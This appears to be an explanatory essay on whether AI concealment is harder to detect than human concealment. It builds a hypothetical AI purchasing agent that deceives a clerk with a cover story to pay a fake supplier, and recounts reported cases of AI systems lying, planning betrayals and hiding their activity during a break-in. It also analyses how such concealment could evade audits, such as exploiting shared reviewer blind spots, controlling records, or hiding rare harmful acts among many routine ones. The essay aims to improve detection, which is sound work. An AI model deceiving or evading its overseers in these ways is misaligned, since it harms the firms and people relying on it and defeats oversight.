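# Whether Concealment by AI Systems Is Harder for Humans to Detect Than Concealment by Humans

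## What counts as concealment, as detection and as a difference in kind

An AI system conceals something when it acts so that people do not learn a fact they would want to know. People have always done this to one another, and companies, courts and governments have long experience in catching them. The open question is whether concealment by AI systems is harder for people to detect than concealment by a skilled human and, if so, whether the difference is one of degree or of kind.

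Suppose an AI agent (a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks on its own) manages a firm's suppliers. It asks a clerk in the purchasing department to open an account for a new supplier and pay the first invoice in two halves, falsely claiming that the supplier's bank rejects large transfers. The supplier does not exist, and each half payment falls just below the sum that requires a manager's approval. The clerk carries out the request because she has done each of these steps dozens of times for good reasons.

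She is invented, but OpenAI reported a small version of her case in 2023. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) recounts how its model GPT-4 got past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The model pretended to be a person with a vision disability, and a human worker solved the puzzle for it.

How much the clerk could have seen matters because rules about refusing orders depend on it. People's Law School, a Canadian legal-information service, says workers "don't have to follow instructions that are unreasonable or unlawful", which permits them to refuse but doesn't require it. Military law goes further and punishes some people who obey. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, a subordinate who commits a war crime on orders escapes responsibility only if he had a legal duty to obey, he did not know that the order was unlawful,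 and the order was not "manifestly unlawful". Charles Garraway, a member of the British delegation that negotiated the statute, explains these conditions in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024).

The idea goes back to a German trial after the First World War, in which members of a submarine crew were accused of machine-gunning survivors of a hospital ship, the *Llandovery Castle*. The court held that subordinates can normally count on an order being legal, but that these men could not, since everybody knows that killing defenceless people in lifeboats is a crime. It also noted that they knew the facts, because they had questioned the people in the boats. A similar rule could require people to refuse any manifestly wrong work that an AI system requests. It would cover people in the officers' position, but it would not help the clerk, because she sees two ordinary payments.

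### Concealment, lies and cover stories

Concealment can mean staying silent, hiding traces, or giving a false account. A cover story is a false account that makes visible actions look innocent, as the bank's limit does for the two payments. The sender may also fit the story to what it knows about the recipient, which researchers call tailoring. For example, an agent that has read the clerk's old messages can choose an excuse like those she has accepted before.

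Lying is narrower than concealment. James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that the other person believe it to be true. Someone who stays silent makes no statement and so does not lie, though silence can deceive. Deception, unlike lying, requires that someone actually come to hold a false belief.

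True statements can also deceive. In one of Mahon's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she went out with him the night before. So a cover story may consist largely of true sentences, and someone who checks each one may find nothing wrong.

Philosophers disagree over whether hiding a fact is deception if it produces no false belief. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan counted it as "negative deception", as when someone hides a section of the newspaper to keep another person from reading about an earthquake. Mahon answers that the victim is ignorant rather than mistaken. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, likewise distinguishes lying, deception and withholding information. In an earlier book, however, he argued that withholding can amount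 to deception if someone owes the information, as when a tax adviser keeps quiet about an exemption her client could claim. Mahon, in *Lying and Deception*, his review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, doubted that the client's expectation is enough to show that the adviser intends to deceive. This report need not settle the dispute, because concealment covers all these cases. The cases do differ in practice, because only a false account gives its target a claim to check.

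Definitions based on belief and intention are hard to apply to software, because researchers dispute whether language models have either. Park and Goldstein's group avoid this problem by defining deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, which requires only a pattern of behaviour. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, add a narrower term, strategic deception, that fits the present question better. It applies when a system can produce true output but produces false output where rewards or instructions favour it. This distinguishes it from hallucination, in which language models state falsehoods that serve no purpose.

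If the purchasing agent had hallucinated the bank's limit, the clerk would hold the same false belief. She could not tell hallucination from concealment by reading one message. Telling them apart requires comparing many of the agent's explanations to see whether the false ones cluster in cases where the truth would have stopped a payment.

### Suspicion, discovery and attribution

Detection means coming to believe, on good grounds, that another party is hiding something. A manager who assumes every explanation is a lie will be right about every lie without detecting any of them, so a rate of caught lies means little without the rate of false accusations.

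Suspicion is weaker than a firm conclusion that someone is deceiving. Levine (2014), in his truth-default theory, describes it as a state of suspended judgement between that conclusion and the ordinary habit of taking people at their word. The clerk might become suspicious by wondering why a bank would refuse a large transfer. Discovering the hidden fact is a stronger result, as when an auditor visits the supplier's address and finds a car park. Attribution goes further and requires knowing who hid the fact. The car park doesn't show whether the agent created the false supplier on its own, on an employee's instructions, or under an intruder's control.

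These results need not arrive in order. Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, had participants fill in an online survey over ten weeks, every time they felt that they had detected a lie. Many of the lies came to light without any prior suspicion. The paper gives the example of a man whose girlfriend has told him that she must study all weekend, and who later comes across a photograph of her at Saturday's party. The survey could not record lies that nobody noticed, and the participants' feeling of having caught a lie was the only test of whether they had. Still, it gives a reason not to treat suspicion as a necessary first stage, since a system that never arouses suspicion can still leave evidence of what it concealed.

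### Who detects, and by what means

The clerk may never learn that the bank's limit was false, even if her firm finds the fraud at the end of the quarter. Detection by one person and detection by an organization are therefore different events, with their own rates and delays. Detection delay is the time from the start of the concealed act to its discovery. It can matter as much as the detection rate, because a firm that finds every false supplier, but only after three years, has still lost three years of payments.

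Organizations routinely commission audits, separate duties so that nobody can both approve a payment and make it, ask outsiders such as banks for confirmation, and run tip lines for staff. These checks can work even if nobody who deals with the deceiver realizes the story is false.

The ways of checking also differ. In passive judgement, a person decides whether a speaker is lying only from what the speaker says and how they say it. In experiments, people do only slightly better than chance at this, and they tend to judge statements true more often than they are, which researchers call truth bias. An evidence-based check compares the account with records, physical facts or what other people say. Sánchez and her co-authors make nearly the same distinction between behavioural cues and non-behavioural information, and their participants found the non-behavioural information more useful.

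Levine also distinguishes coherence, the absence of contradictions within a story, from correspondence, its agreement with what the listener knows from elsewhere. Correspondence is usually the better guide to the truth. The distinction will matter for AI systems because a telephone call to the bank, for example, can show that a story is false even when it contains no contradictions.

### Two neighbouring questions

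Many studies test whether people can recognise machine-written text, which is different from detecting deception by an AI. Most people do badly at the task. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon book reviews, cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants picked out AI-written self-descriptions with 50 to 52% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. In other work, training raised accuracy to only about 55%. However, people who use language models daily for writing identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to the passages that gave it away.

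Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies of text, images and voices from 2025 and 2026, which yielded 34 estimates of detection accuracy. Eight were statistically above 50%, including only two of the 24 estimates for text. This count somewhat understates people's ability, because Ramos based the margin of error on the number of judges, and several studies had fewer than ten. Two raters who spotted AI-written application statements with 97% and 99% accuracy therefore do not count as better than chance. One small study in the review, of 21 women in text conversations, is more suggestive than the totals. Accuracy was 52% among those not warned that their partner might be an AI and 85% among those who were.

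None of this measures the detection of lies, since a machine can write a true report and a person can write a false one. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, therefore had 1,054 participants rate news fragments on two separate scales, one from "machine" to "human" and one from "fake" to "legitimate". Ratings of human and machine text overlapped almost completely on both. The use of separate scales is more valuable than that result, because the study included so little human writing. About 98% of the fragments were written by models that are now well out of date, so if the 2,318 judgements were spread evenly across the fragments, perhaps 46 were of human writing.

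The clerk knows that an AI agent wrote to her, so skill at spotting machine prose would not have helped her detect what it hid. Recognizing a machine and detecting its concealment are the same task only when the machine is hiding that it is a machine, as in the CAPTCHA case or with CICERO, a program that Meta built to play the negotiation game *Diplomacy*. After ten minutes offline, CICERO told a human player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

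The other related question is whether AI systems are inclined to deceive. Many experiments instruct a model to lie and then count how many people believe it, which shows the model's ability to deceive but not how often it would lie without the instruction. Jones and Bergen list three sources of deceptive-looking behaviour: examples in the training text, direct reward during later training, and instructions in the conversation. These experiments demonstrate only the last. CICERO comes closer to evidence of inclination, since Meta had tried to make it largely honest and Park and colleagues found it planning betrayals anyway, but it was playing a game that rewards betrayal.

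AI concealment is hard to detect if people are unlikely to find out when a system is hiding something. A system's ability to conceal directly affects that likelihood, while its inclination to conceal matters for the total harm. The two are hard to separate in the record of known cases, because ten discovered cases could mean 20 attempts of which people caught half, or 1,000 attempts of which they caught one in a hundred.

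### Degree and kind

This reference uses its own working rule for when AI concealment is "qualitatively harder" to detect. If people detect AI concealment less often than human concealment with the same check, the difference is one of degree. It becomes a difference in kind if more of the same checking does not restore detection, because an assumption behind the check has failed.

An example with invented numbers shows how the rule works. Suppose each reviewer catches half of all human cover stories and a fifth of an AI system's. If reviewers err independently, the share that *n* of them all miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance that one reviewer catches a given story. Three reviewers then miss 12.5% of the human stories. Ten reviewers miss about 11% of the AI system's, so adding reviewers can close the gap, though it takes more than three times the labour.

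Suppose that 30% of the AI system's stories exploit a blind spot that all reviewers share, and that a single reviewer's catch rate is still a fifth. This is correlated failure, in which several checks miss the same case for the same reason and so together catch fewer cases than they would if they failed independently.

| Reviewers | Human stories missed | AI stories missed, reviewers independent | AI stories missed, shared blind spot |
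|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 51% | 56% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 32% |
| 30 | about 0% | 0.1% | 30% |

The two AI columns are identical with one reviewer and close with three. An experiment that gives each story to a single judge therefore cannot show whether a difference is one of degree or in kind, however many judges it recruits. To find out, researchers have to add checks to each story and measure whether the misses keep falling.

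One assumption that can fail is that reviewers are independent. Another is that forging records takes effort. An auditor who asks for ten supporting documents instead of one makes a human forger's work much harder, but gains little against a system that can produce ten consistent documents as easily as one. A third is that an accomplice may talk. Human schemes that need many people risk including someone with a conscience or a grudge. The clerk helped without knowing it, because she believed the story, so she has nothing to confess and a second tip line would not give her anything to report.

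Human deceivers break these assumptions too. Auditors share blind spots about people, and con artists also use helpers who don't know about the con. A difference is one of kind only if the assumption holds well enough against skilled humans and fails against AI systems. Even then, it applies only to a particular check and does not make the concealment undetectable. If reading more documents stops helping, calling the bank may still work. A difference of degree can be the worse problem in practice, for example if a firm needs ten reviewers but can pay for only three.

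## The two arguments and what each predicts

A call to the bank would expose the purchasing agent's story, but someone has to make the call. People who expect AI concealment to be harder to detect think an AI system will give others fewer reasons to do so. The reply is that a well-run firm confirms such things routinely, without waiting for a reason.

### Why AI concealment might be harder to detect

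Paul Martin of Coventry University's Protective Security Lab and Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute took the first view in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a January 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. They wrote that "AI insiders will be harder to find than their human counterparts." By an insider they mean a person or AI system that betrays an organization's trust by misusing the access it was given. They reasoned that AI systems will be better than people at learning how to avoid detection because they can take in more information and spot patterns in it better.

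In a longer paper that spring, *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), Martin and Mercer wrote more cautiously that an AI insider *might* be even harder to detect than a human one. Besides citing its speed and capacity for data, they added that its training data probably include every known insider case in history and that its strangeness makes it hard for people to understand.

These reasons are uneven. Speed lets an agent finish its work between two audits, but it doesn't make the story more believable. The known insider cases could teach a system how people got caught, but investigators can read the same cases. Strangeness could work either way, since odd behaviour also makes colleagues ask questions. More importantly, none of the reasons identifies the check that would fail. A fuller version of the argument does:

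1. Checks catch liars because liars contradict themselves, because false evidence takes effort to make, and because accomplices talk.
2. An AI system contradicts itself less than a person does, makes false evidence cheaply, and needs fewer helpers who know what they are helping with.
3. It can fit its story to each listener.
4. So the checks fail more often.

Park and colleagues made part of this case in 2023, when they warned that AI would let fraudsters tailor scams to individual victims and run far more of them. Their warning was about criminals who use AI, for example to imitate a relative's voice on the phone, but an AI system that hides its own actions could draw on the same abilities.

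The first premise is true of some checks, such as repeated interviews, requests for more documents and tip lines, but not of the call to the bank, which doesn't depend on contradictions, effort or accomplices. The conclusion therefore follows only for the checks that the first premise describes.

The second premise combines three claims, and some could be true while others are false. One is that AI systems contradict themselves less than people do, which needs to be measured. Park and colleagues list consistency tests among the methods for detecting AI deception, and those tests would be useless against a system that never contradicted itself.

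The argument that AI systems can easily fabricate evidence is most plausible for text. The purchasing agent can write an invoice, a delivery note and a friendly email from the supplier within seconds, but it can't build a warehouse on the car park. Martin and Mercer regard physical ability as a significant difference between humans and AI systems, at least for now. They were discussing sabotage and violence, but the same limit applies to forging physical evidence. Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* points out that an AI system might get round this limit by persuading people to act on its behalf. Those people might become suspicious about the purpose of the work.

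The claim about helpers needs qualifying, because unwitting helpers can still answer an investigator's questions. The clerk won't prompt an investigation, since she has nothing to report. But if an auditor asks why she split the payment, she will say that the agent told her about the bank's limit, and the auditor can then call the bank.

An AI system can also work with copies of itself. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they divided up the work, and some explored ways to conceal their activity, according to The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control*. Copies may be less likely than human accomplices to report one another. However, they have to exchange messages to cooperate, and messages on a company's computers can leave a record that a spoken conversation doesn't.

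### Why existing checks might still work

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They see deception by AI systems as an important engineering problem that developers can address before and after release. They also think most of the defence should sit outside the model. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send emails to trick people into giving up passwords. A model has no information about whether the persuasive email it writes is for marketing or for a crime. Email filters, browser protections and staff training are better defences, and companies developed them against human attackers.

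They apply the same reasoning to an AI system that acts against its owner's wishes. Financial controls and safety regulations already add layers of protection around consequential decisions. Applied to concealment, the argument is that organizations catch skilled liars by comparing their statements with records and with what outsiders, such as banks, confirm. A bank's answer doesn't depend on how fluent the liar is. Skilled people have long tried to beat these comparisons, so a more fluent liar should gain little.

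Narayanan and Kapoor add that defenders also have AI and can examine a system's internal workings, which no employer can do with an employee. Redwood Research says a developer can also erase an AI system's memory and run many versions of the same sting operation on it, whereas a human spy who survived the first one would be wary of the second.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) gives the reply partial support. It recommends that the US government adapt its established measures against human insiders, such as continuous evaluation and monitoring, to the AI models it uses in sensitive work. It calls the risk from those models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose. That phrase refers to the models' access and the harm they could do, so it doesn't imply that the same methods will catch models and people equally often.

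Pistillo and colleagues think AI may currently pose a higher risk than human insiders, because most existing rules define an insider as a person and so may not cover AI models. They also want controls that prevent harm from models that have evaded both testing and monitoring, which implies that they don't expect detection to work every time.

The reply assumes that the liar doesn't control the records. Suppose the purchasing agent also keeps the file of supplier contacts. An auditor who wants outside confirmation calls the number the agent entered for the supplier in that file. She believes she has checked independently, but she is still relying on the agent's word. Human fraudsters can do this too, which is a good reason for a firm to have someone else keep the file.

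Firms that use agents may drop that separation, since much of the saving comes from letting one system do several people's jobs. Martin and Mercer note that organizations choose AI systems because they process so much data, so the systems get wide access. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is the principle of least privilege, under which a system gets only the access its task requires, and this works for firms that follow it. Narayanan and Kapoor are less hopeful about having a person approve every action, because they think the approver often ends up agreeing without checking.

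Someone still has to weigh outside evidence, even when it is good. Park and colleagues describe experiments with *Hoodwinked*, a game in which one player secretly kills the others and the survivors vote on whom to banish. In one game, a witness said she had seen GPT-4's character commit a murder. The model replied that it had been in the bathroom the whole time and that the witness was framing it. This alibi was internally consistent, and only the witness's account contradicted it. More advanced models were typically better than smaller ones at persuading the group not to banish them. A bank statement is harder to explain away than a witness's account, but a reviewer who lets the agent explain the discrepancy is again relying partly on the agent's story.

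The claim that organizations designed their checks against skilled people is also weaker than it sounds. Martin and Mercer describe personnel security, the discipline of managing human insiders, as a set of customs and practices, many of them supported by limited evidence. Long use of these checks doesn't show much about whether they work, because the insiders who beat them don't appear in the record. This weakens the first argument too. If organizations are bad at catching skilled humans, AI concealment could be very hard to detect and still be no harder to detect than human concealment.

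The two sides also draw opposite lessons from a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system has to perform reliably in less critical work before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. Martin and Mercer worry that a system which is nearly always accurate could get away with one very damaging lie, because its users have stopped checking. A trial period could plausibly both weed out agents that misbehave early and make people less careful with the agents that pass.

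Both camps would largely keep existing security checks, but they disagree about how much must be added. Martin and Mercer say that the basic principles of personnel security, screening before granting trust and monitoring afterwards, also apply to AI insiders. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. Schuett (2026) leans further towards the first view in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, concluding from the Hugging Face break-in that traditional security controls aren't enough for software that improvises while using legitimate credentials.

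### When listeners compare notes

The second and third premises of the first argument are in tension. Suppose the agent tells the clerk that the bank rejects large transfers. The treasurer deals with the bank every week and would know that this is false, so the agent tells him that the supplier asked for two payments for tax reasons. Each story suits its listener, but if the two discuss the payment over lunch, they will find that they heard different explanations.

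The agent's risk of being caught grows quickly with the number of listeners. Ten people with ten different stories form 45 pairs, and any pair could expose the contradiction by comparing stories. If each pair has an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one pair does is 36%. With 20 people, there are 190 pairs and the chance is 85%.

An agent can avoid this by telling everyone the same story and changing only the emphasis. It tells the clerk, who hates delays, that two smaller transfers will arrive today. It tells the treasurer, who hates mistakes, that two smaller transfers avoid a rejection. If they compare notes, their accounts match, and each may believe the lie more because the other seems to confirm it, even though both heard it from the agent.

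But this removes the best reason for tailoring, which was to avoid telling people things they know to be false. The treasurer knows that the bank has no such limit, however gently the agent puts it. A single story has to fit what every listener knows, and the more different things they know, the fewer stories will fit. An AI system can therefore combine consistency and tailoring only in a weaker form than the argument suggests.

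If the firm keeps the agent's messages, someone can search them and compare what it told the clerk with what it told the treasurer, even if the two never meet. Employers rarely have a similar record of what people say. Redwood Research points out that human spies can meet and plan outside work, where nobody is monitoring them.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, that wouldn't protect the clerk from a tailored request, because the agent asks her to do a routine part of her job, and nothing about it appears to be against her interests.

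### What several checks catch together

So far "the checks" have been a single thing, but a firm has several, and correlated failure limits what they catch together. Suppose that three checks catch 30%, 20% and 10% of false suppliers, and that an AI system creates 1,000 of them. The first check catches 300. If the checks are independent, the second catches a fifth of the remaining 700, which is 140, and the third catches a tenth of the remaining 560, which is 56. Together they catch 496, or 49.6%:

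1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.496

Now suppose that the two weaker checks catch only suppliers that the strongest one also catches. The total is then 300, or 30%. Each check still scores exactly what it scored before when the firm tests it alone. A firm that tested its checks one at a time could believe that it was catching half of all false suppliers when it was catching less than a third. (Overlap can also be lower than chance would produce. If each check catches only cases that the other two miss, the total is 60%.)

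Checks that use the same evidence tend to catch and miss the same cases. If a manager reads the agent's explanation, an accountant matches the invoice to the order and an auditor samples the paperwork, all three are reading what the agent wrote. Three readers may do little better than one if a system keeps all the paperwork consistent, whereas a human forger who gets a date wrong in one document and a name wrong in another gives each reader a separate chance to notice. Replacing one reader with a call to the bank could help even if the call alone caught no more cases than that reader did.

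The same problem arises when the checkers are alike. Redwood Research notes that spies are very unlikely to make up even a tenth of a company's staff, so a randomly chosen colleague is probably an honest reviewer. But if one copy of an AI model is dishonest, the others may well be too, so having them review one another's work adds little. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that attackers can exploit a flaw in one model across every application that relies on it, as worms once spread through Microsoft Windows. They raise this as an objection to concentrating AI in a few companies, but it also weakens their appeal to layers of protection if several layers run on the same model.

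People can cause correlated failure too. A finance director with the power to overrule the manager, the accountant and the auditor can defeat all three checks at once. Supporting the first argument therefore requires evidence that checks are more likely to fail together against AI systems than against skilled people.

### Many small acts

An AI system can carry out far more concealed acts than a person, and this affects detection in two ways. Suppose that each act has a 1% chance of discovery and that the agent commits 500 of them independently. The chance that people discover at least one is:

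1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.993

So the firm is almost certain to find something. A human who commits 20 such acts has only an 18% chance of being caught. On this measure, the prolific AI system is much easier to catch.

Detection is no easier when measured by the share of acts discovered. The firm can expect to discover only about five of the 500 acts, unless the first discovery leads to the rest. Following up on a discovery matters more than improving the original check. Doubling the chance of discovering each act would raise the expected number to ten, while an investigation that started from one discovery and traced only a tenth of the other acts would find about 50.

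Concealment by AI systems may be easier to investigate once discovered, because they work on computers that keep logs. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 agent actions after the July break-in. Redwood Research also argues that a developer who catches an AI system once can run further experiments on it, whereas catching one spy may leave the others hidden. Both advantages shrink if the agent can edit its own logs, or if investigators treat the first discovery as an isolated mistake.

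The 99.3% also depends on the acts being independent. If all 500 instead use the same trick, and the firm's check has a 1% chance of recognizing it, the firm has a 1% chance of finding all of them and a 99% chance of finding none. The average is still five discoveries, but most firms in this position would never know they had a problem.

Redwood Research points out that an AI system could also hide a few harmful acts among a very large number of ordinary ones. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 of an agent's actions a day, chosen at random, and one of that day's actions is harmful. The reviewer has a 10% chance of reading the harmful one if the agent takes 1,000 actions that day, and a 1% chance if it takes 10,000. So a system that misbehaves only once may be less likely to be caught the more actions it takes, though one that misbehaves often is likely to be caught.

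### Where the predictions differ

Tests of passive judgement are a poor way to decide between the two arguments. People barely beat chance even at detecting human lies, so their accuracy could fall only a little further with an AI system. A study in which people failed to spot an AI system's lies would fit both arguments.

Evidence-based checks separate the two arguments better, as long as the researcher varies the source of the evidence. Under both arguments, the call to the bank may work. Their predictions differ about documents that the agent could have written itself, and about whether real organizations will keep enough evidence out of the agent's reach.

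The reply is weakest on tips. Narayanan and Kapoor favour legal protection for whistleblowers, but protection only helps people who have something to report. The clerk's colleagues might notice that the goods never arrived, but a tip about the result comes later than a tip about the plan.

Detection delay depends on the agent's pace as well as its skill. If each act has a 1% chance of discovery, the chance of at least one discovery passes 50% at the 69th act. A person who commits two acts a week reaches that point after about eight months. An agent could reach it in an hour, but if the firm checks its payments only at the end of each month, the agent may finish all 500 acts before the first check. The delay in days would then be short but the loss large, so a fair comparison has to include both delay and loss.

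| | If AI concealment is harder to detect | If existing checks carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Passive judgement | Accuracy falls to chance or below, and people believe AI lies more often than human ones | Accuracy changes little, and organizations lose little because they don't depend on it |
| Evidence-based checks | Catch rates fall, most of all for documents that the AI system could have written, and asking for more documents hardly helps | Catch rates match those for skilled humans as long as the evidence comes from outside the system's reach |
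| Tips | Fewer tips, because fewer people know about the scheme | People still report missing goods and odd payments, and monitoring of the system replaces some of the tips from accomplices |
| Detection delay | Longer in days, or more acts completed before the first discovery | No longer than for humans, and shorter where logs let one discovery lead to the rest |

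## How well people detect human liars in experiments

Psychologists have been testing how well people detect one another's lies since at least 1941, and their results are the baseline for comparison with AI. People do barely better than chance when they judge passively, without questioning the speaker or checking what was said, but considerably better when they use some methods of doing so.

### Passive judgement

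In the standard experiment, some participants make true and false statements, and strangers judge which are which. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined 206 published and unpublished reports of such experiments, with 24,483 judges. In a typical study, 41 people judged 16 messages, each lasting just under a minute. They excluded studies whose judges had special training or aids such as a polygraph.

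The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognized 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies. Average accuracy for separate groups of judges ranged from 31% to 73%, but it varied most in studies with few judgements, where luck affects the average most.

In 19 studies, people whose jobs expose them to lies, including police officers, judges and auditors, judged the same messages as other participants and were about as accurate. If an auditor is very good at finding fraud, her skill lies in examining records rather than reading faces.

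A few professionals might still be exceptionally good at spotting lies. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that psychologists O'Sullivan and Ekman say they have found police officers and psychotherapists with a talent for spotting lies in their own field. Bond and DePaulo disagree, and they devised a statistical method to correct for the errors that short tests produce. For example, someone who guesses on a test of 16 messages has a 3.8% chance of getting at least 12 right, so in a group of 41 guessers, one or two would be expected to score at least 75%.

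Judges who read a transcript did about as well as those who watched a video with sound. Those who watched silent video did worst, with 50.5% accuracy. Having no face or voice therefore does little to help an AI agent that communicates only in writing avoid detection.

### Truth bias and the share of lies

Bond and DePaulo's judges called about 56% of messages true, although in most of the studies exactly half were true. In his truth-default theory, Levine attributes this truth bias to a habit of believing people until something prompts doubt. The habit is sensible, because most statements are true and nobody could check them all. It may well be stronger outside the laboratory, where no experimenter asks people whether they have just heard a lie.

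A rival explanation, the adaptive lie detector account, is that people do not believe others by default. They use whatever clues a statement offers and, when the clues are poor, rely on what they know about the situation, which is usually that most people are honest. If someone works where lying is common, the adaptive account predicts that she will lean towards disbelief from the start, whereas truth-default theory predicts that she will become suspicious only when something prompts her to.

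Under either account, people who lean towards answering "true" will be right about truths more often than about lies. Researchers call this the veracity effect. It means that a judge's accuracy depends on how many of the statements are lies. If *s* is the share of lies and the judge's two success rates stay at 61% and 47%, then:

accuracy = 0.61 × (1 − *s*) + 0.47 × *s*

| Share of statements that are lies | Judgements that are correct | Accusations of lying that are correct |
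|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 1% |
| 10% | 60% | 12% |
| 50% | 54% | 55% |
| 90% | 48% | 92% |

The judge is equally skilled in every row. A study of AI lies with a larger share of lies than a study of human lies could therefore make AI look harder to detect when it isn't. (Real judges may also become more suspicious where they expect more lies, which the formula ignores.)

The first row is probably closest to office life. If ten of 1,000 requests were lies, the judge would flag about 391 requests and catch fewer than five of the lies. Someone who believed every request would be right 99% of the time, so the purchasing clerk has good reason not to rely on her impressions.

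### Why people do so badly

One common explanation is that people look for the wrong signs. Surveys around the world find that people expect liars to avoid eye contact, for example, but liars don't do so noticeably more than anyone else. The other common explanation is that liars show little sign of lying.

The second explanation has strong support. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 88 behavioural cues in which the median effect size, Cohen's *d*, was 0.10. At that effect size, the averages for liars and truth-tellers are a tenth of a standard deviation apart, and the two groups overlap by 96%. If a cue follows a bell curve in both groups, the highest accuracy possible from that cue alone is Φ(*d*/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 52% for *d* = 0.10.

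In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) used four meta-analyses to test whether people detect lies poorly because they rely on the wrong cues or because the valid cues are weak. In one, they compared 66 cues with judges' decisions and found that people strongly associate lying with an impression of incompetence. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, summarize the conclusion: judges mostly use valid cues and fail mainly because those cues are weak. People may say they look for shifty eyes, but the cues they use are somewhat better than the ones they report. If so, correcting their beliefs about eye contact won't help much.

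Adding more cues hasn't helped much either. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent about $900 million on a programme that taught airport staff to screen passengers on 92 cues. Verschuere and colleagues say that such training has had limited success. Even if all 92 cues were independent, of median strength and perfectly weighted, their combined effect size would be 0.10 × √92, or 0.96, which gives an accuracy of 68%. Real cues overlap, and no screener can track 92 of them while a passenger walks past.

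Bond and DePaulo attribute people's poor detection of lies partly to a stereotype of the liar as someone tormented by guilt. Many liars feel no such guilt, and honest people who badly want to be believed may look nervous. In their data, speakers with a strong motive to be believed seemed less truthful whether or not they were lying. Judges lose little when an AI system shows no nervousness, because nervousness is such poor evidence of lying.

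### Judging by detail alone

Because most cues are weak, Verschuere and colleagues tried telling people to use just one of the better cues and ignore the rest. True accounts tend to contain more detail than invented ones, and more verifiable details, such as a named companion or a card payment. In two of their nine studies, 338 people recruited online read true and false alibis. One group judged how deceptive each alibi was, a second rated only how detailed it was, and a third rated only how verifiable it was.

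The researchers averaged each group's ratings of each statement and used a cut-off from one study to classify the statements in the other. Using ratings of detail or verifiability, they classified 65 to 70% of statements correctly, compared with 50 to 52% using unguided judgements. A single reader would probably do worse, because these figures rely on ratings averaged across several readers. However, in a small live test, four interviewers using a fixed cut-off for detail correctly classified 79% of 44 interviewees.

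Verschuere and colleagues also reported that people judged more accurately by detail alone than by four cues that included detail. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025) repeated this comparison with 549 participants in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*. People given an explicit rule for turning detail into a verdict were right 67% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those who used four cues. Zickfeld and Elbæk count this as a successful replication, but the data were only 1.23 times as likely if the methods differ as if they don't. People who judged by detail without an explicit rule scored 62.4%, slightly below the four-cue group, so the original finding for that method did not replicate. All three groups did better than the 54% average for unaided judges. The replication supports giving people good cues, but gives little reason to think that one cue is better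 than four.

How well judging by detail works also depends on the kind of statement. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, tried it on 505 stories about important events in the writers' lives, about half of them invented. It still beat unguided judgement, but the effect size was only 0.30, compared with 0.97 in one of the earlier studies. They suggest that the earlier interviews had drawn more detail out of honest people. A one-paragraph email to a clerk might give her even less detail to judge.

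### Unexpected questions and held-back evidence

An interviewer can make lying harder by asking questions that a liar has not prepared for. Suppose a purchasing manager invented a supplier and says he inspected its warehouse. He has probably prepared the date and purpose of his visit, but he is less likely to have prepared an answer about where he parked or to be able to sketch the building. An honest manager can answer from memory, while a liar has to invent an answer quickly and then remember it.

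Asking unexpected questions is one of several interview methods meant to make lying take more mental effort. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, cite a meta-analysis in which accuracy was 71% with these methods and 56% with standard interviews. They also warn that researchers have often validated manual methods like these on small samples and on the same data used to develop them. Both practices can make a method look better than it is, so the true gain may be smaller than 15 percentage points.

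In an interview technique called the strategic use of evidence, the interviewer asks for an account before revealing what she already knows. Suppose an auditor is questioning a manager about a supplier and has a photograph showing that the supplier's address is a car park. If she shows it at once, the manager can say that the supplier has just moved. If she first lets him describe a warehouse at that address, he must then either change his account or keep one that the photograph contradicts. An honest manager whose supplier had moved would probably have mentioned it. The interviewer doesn't need to be good at reading people, but she does need a fact that the liar doesn't know she has.

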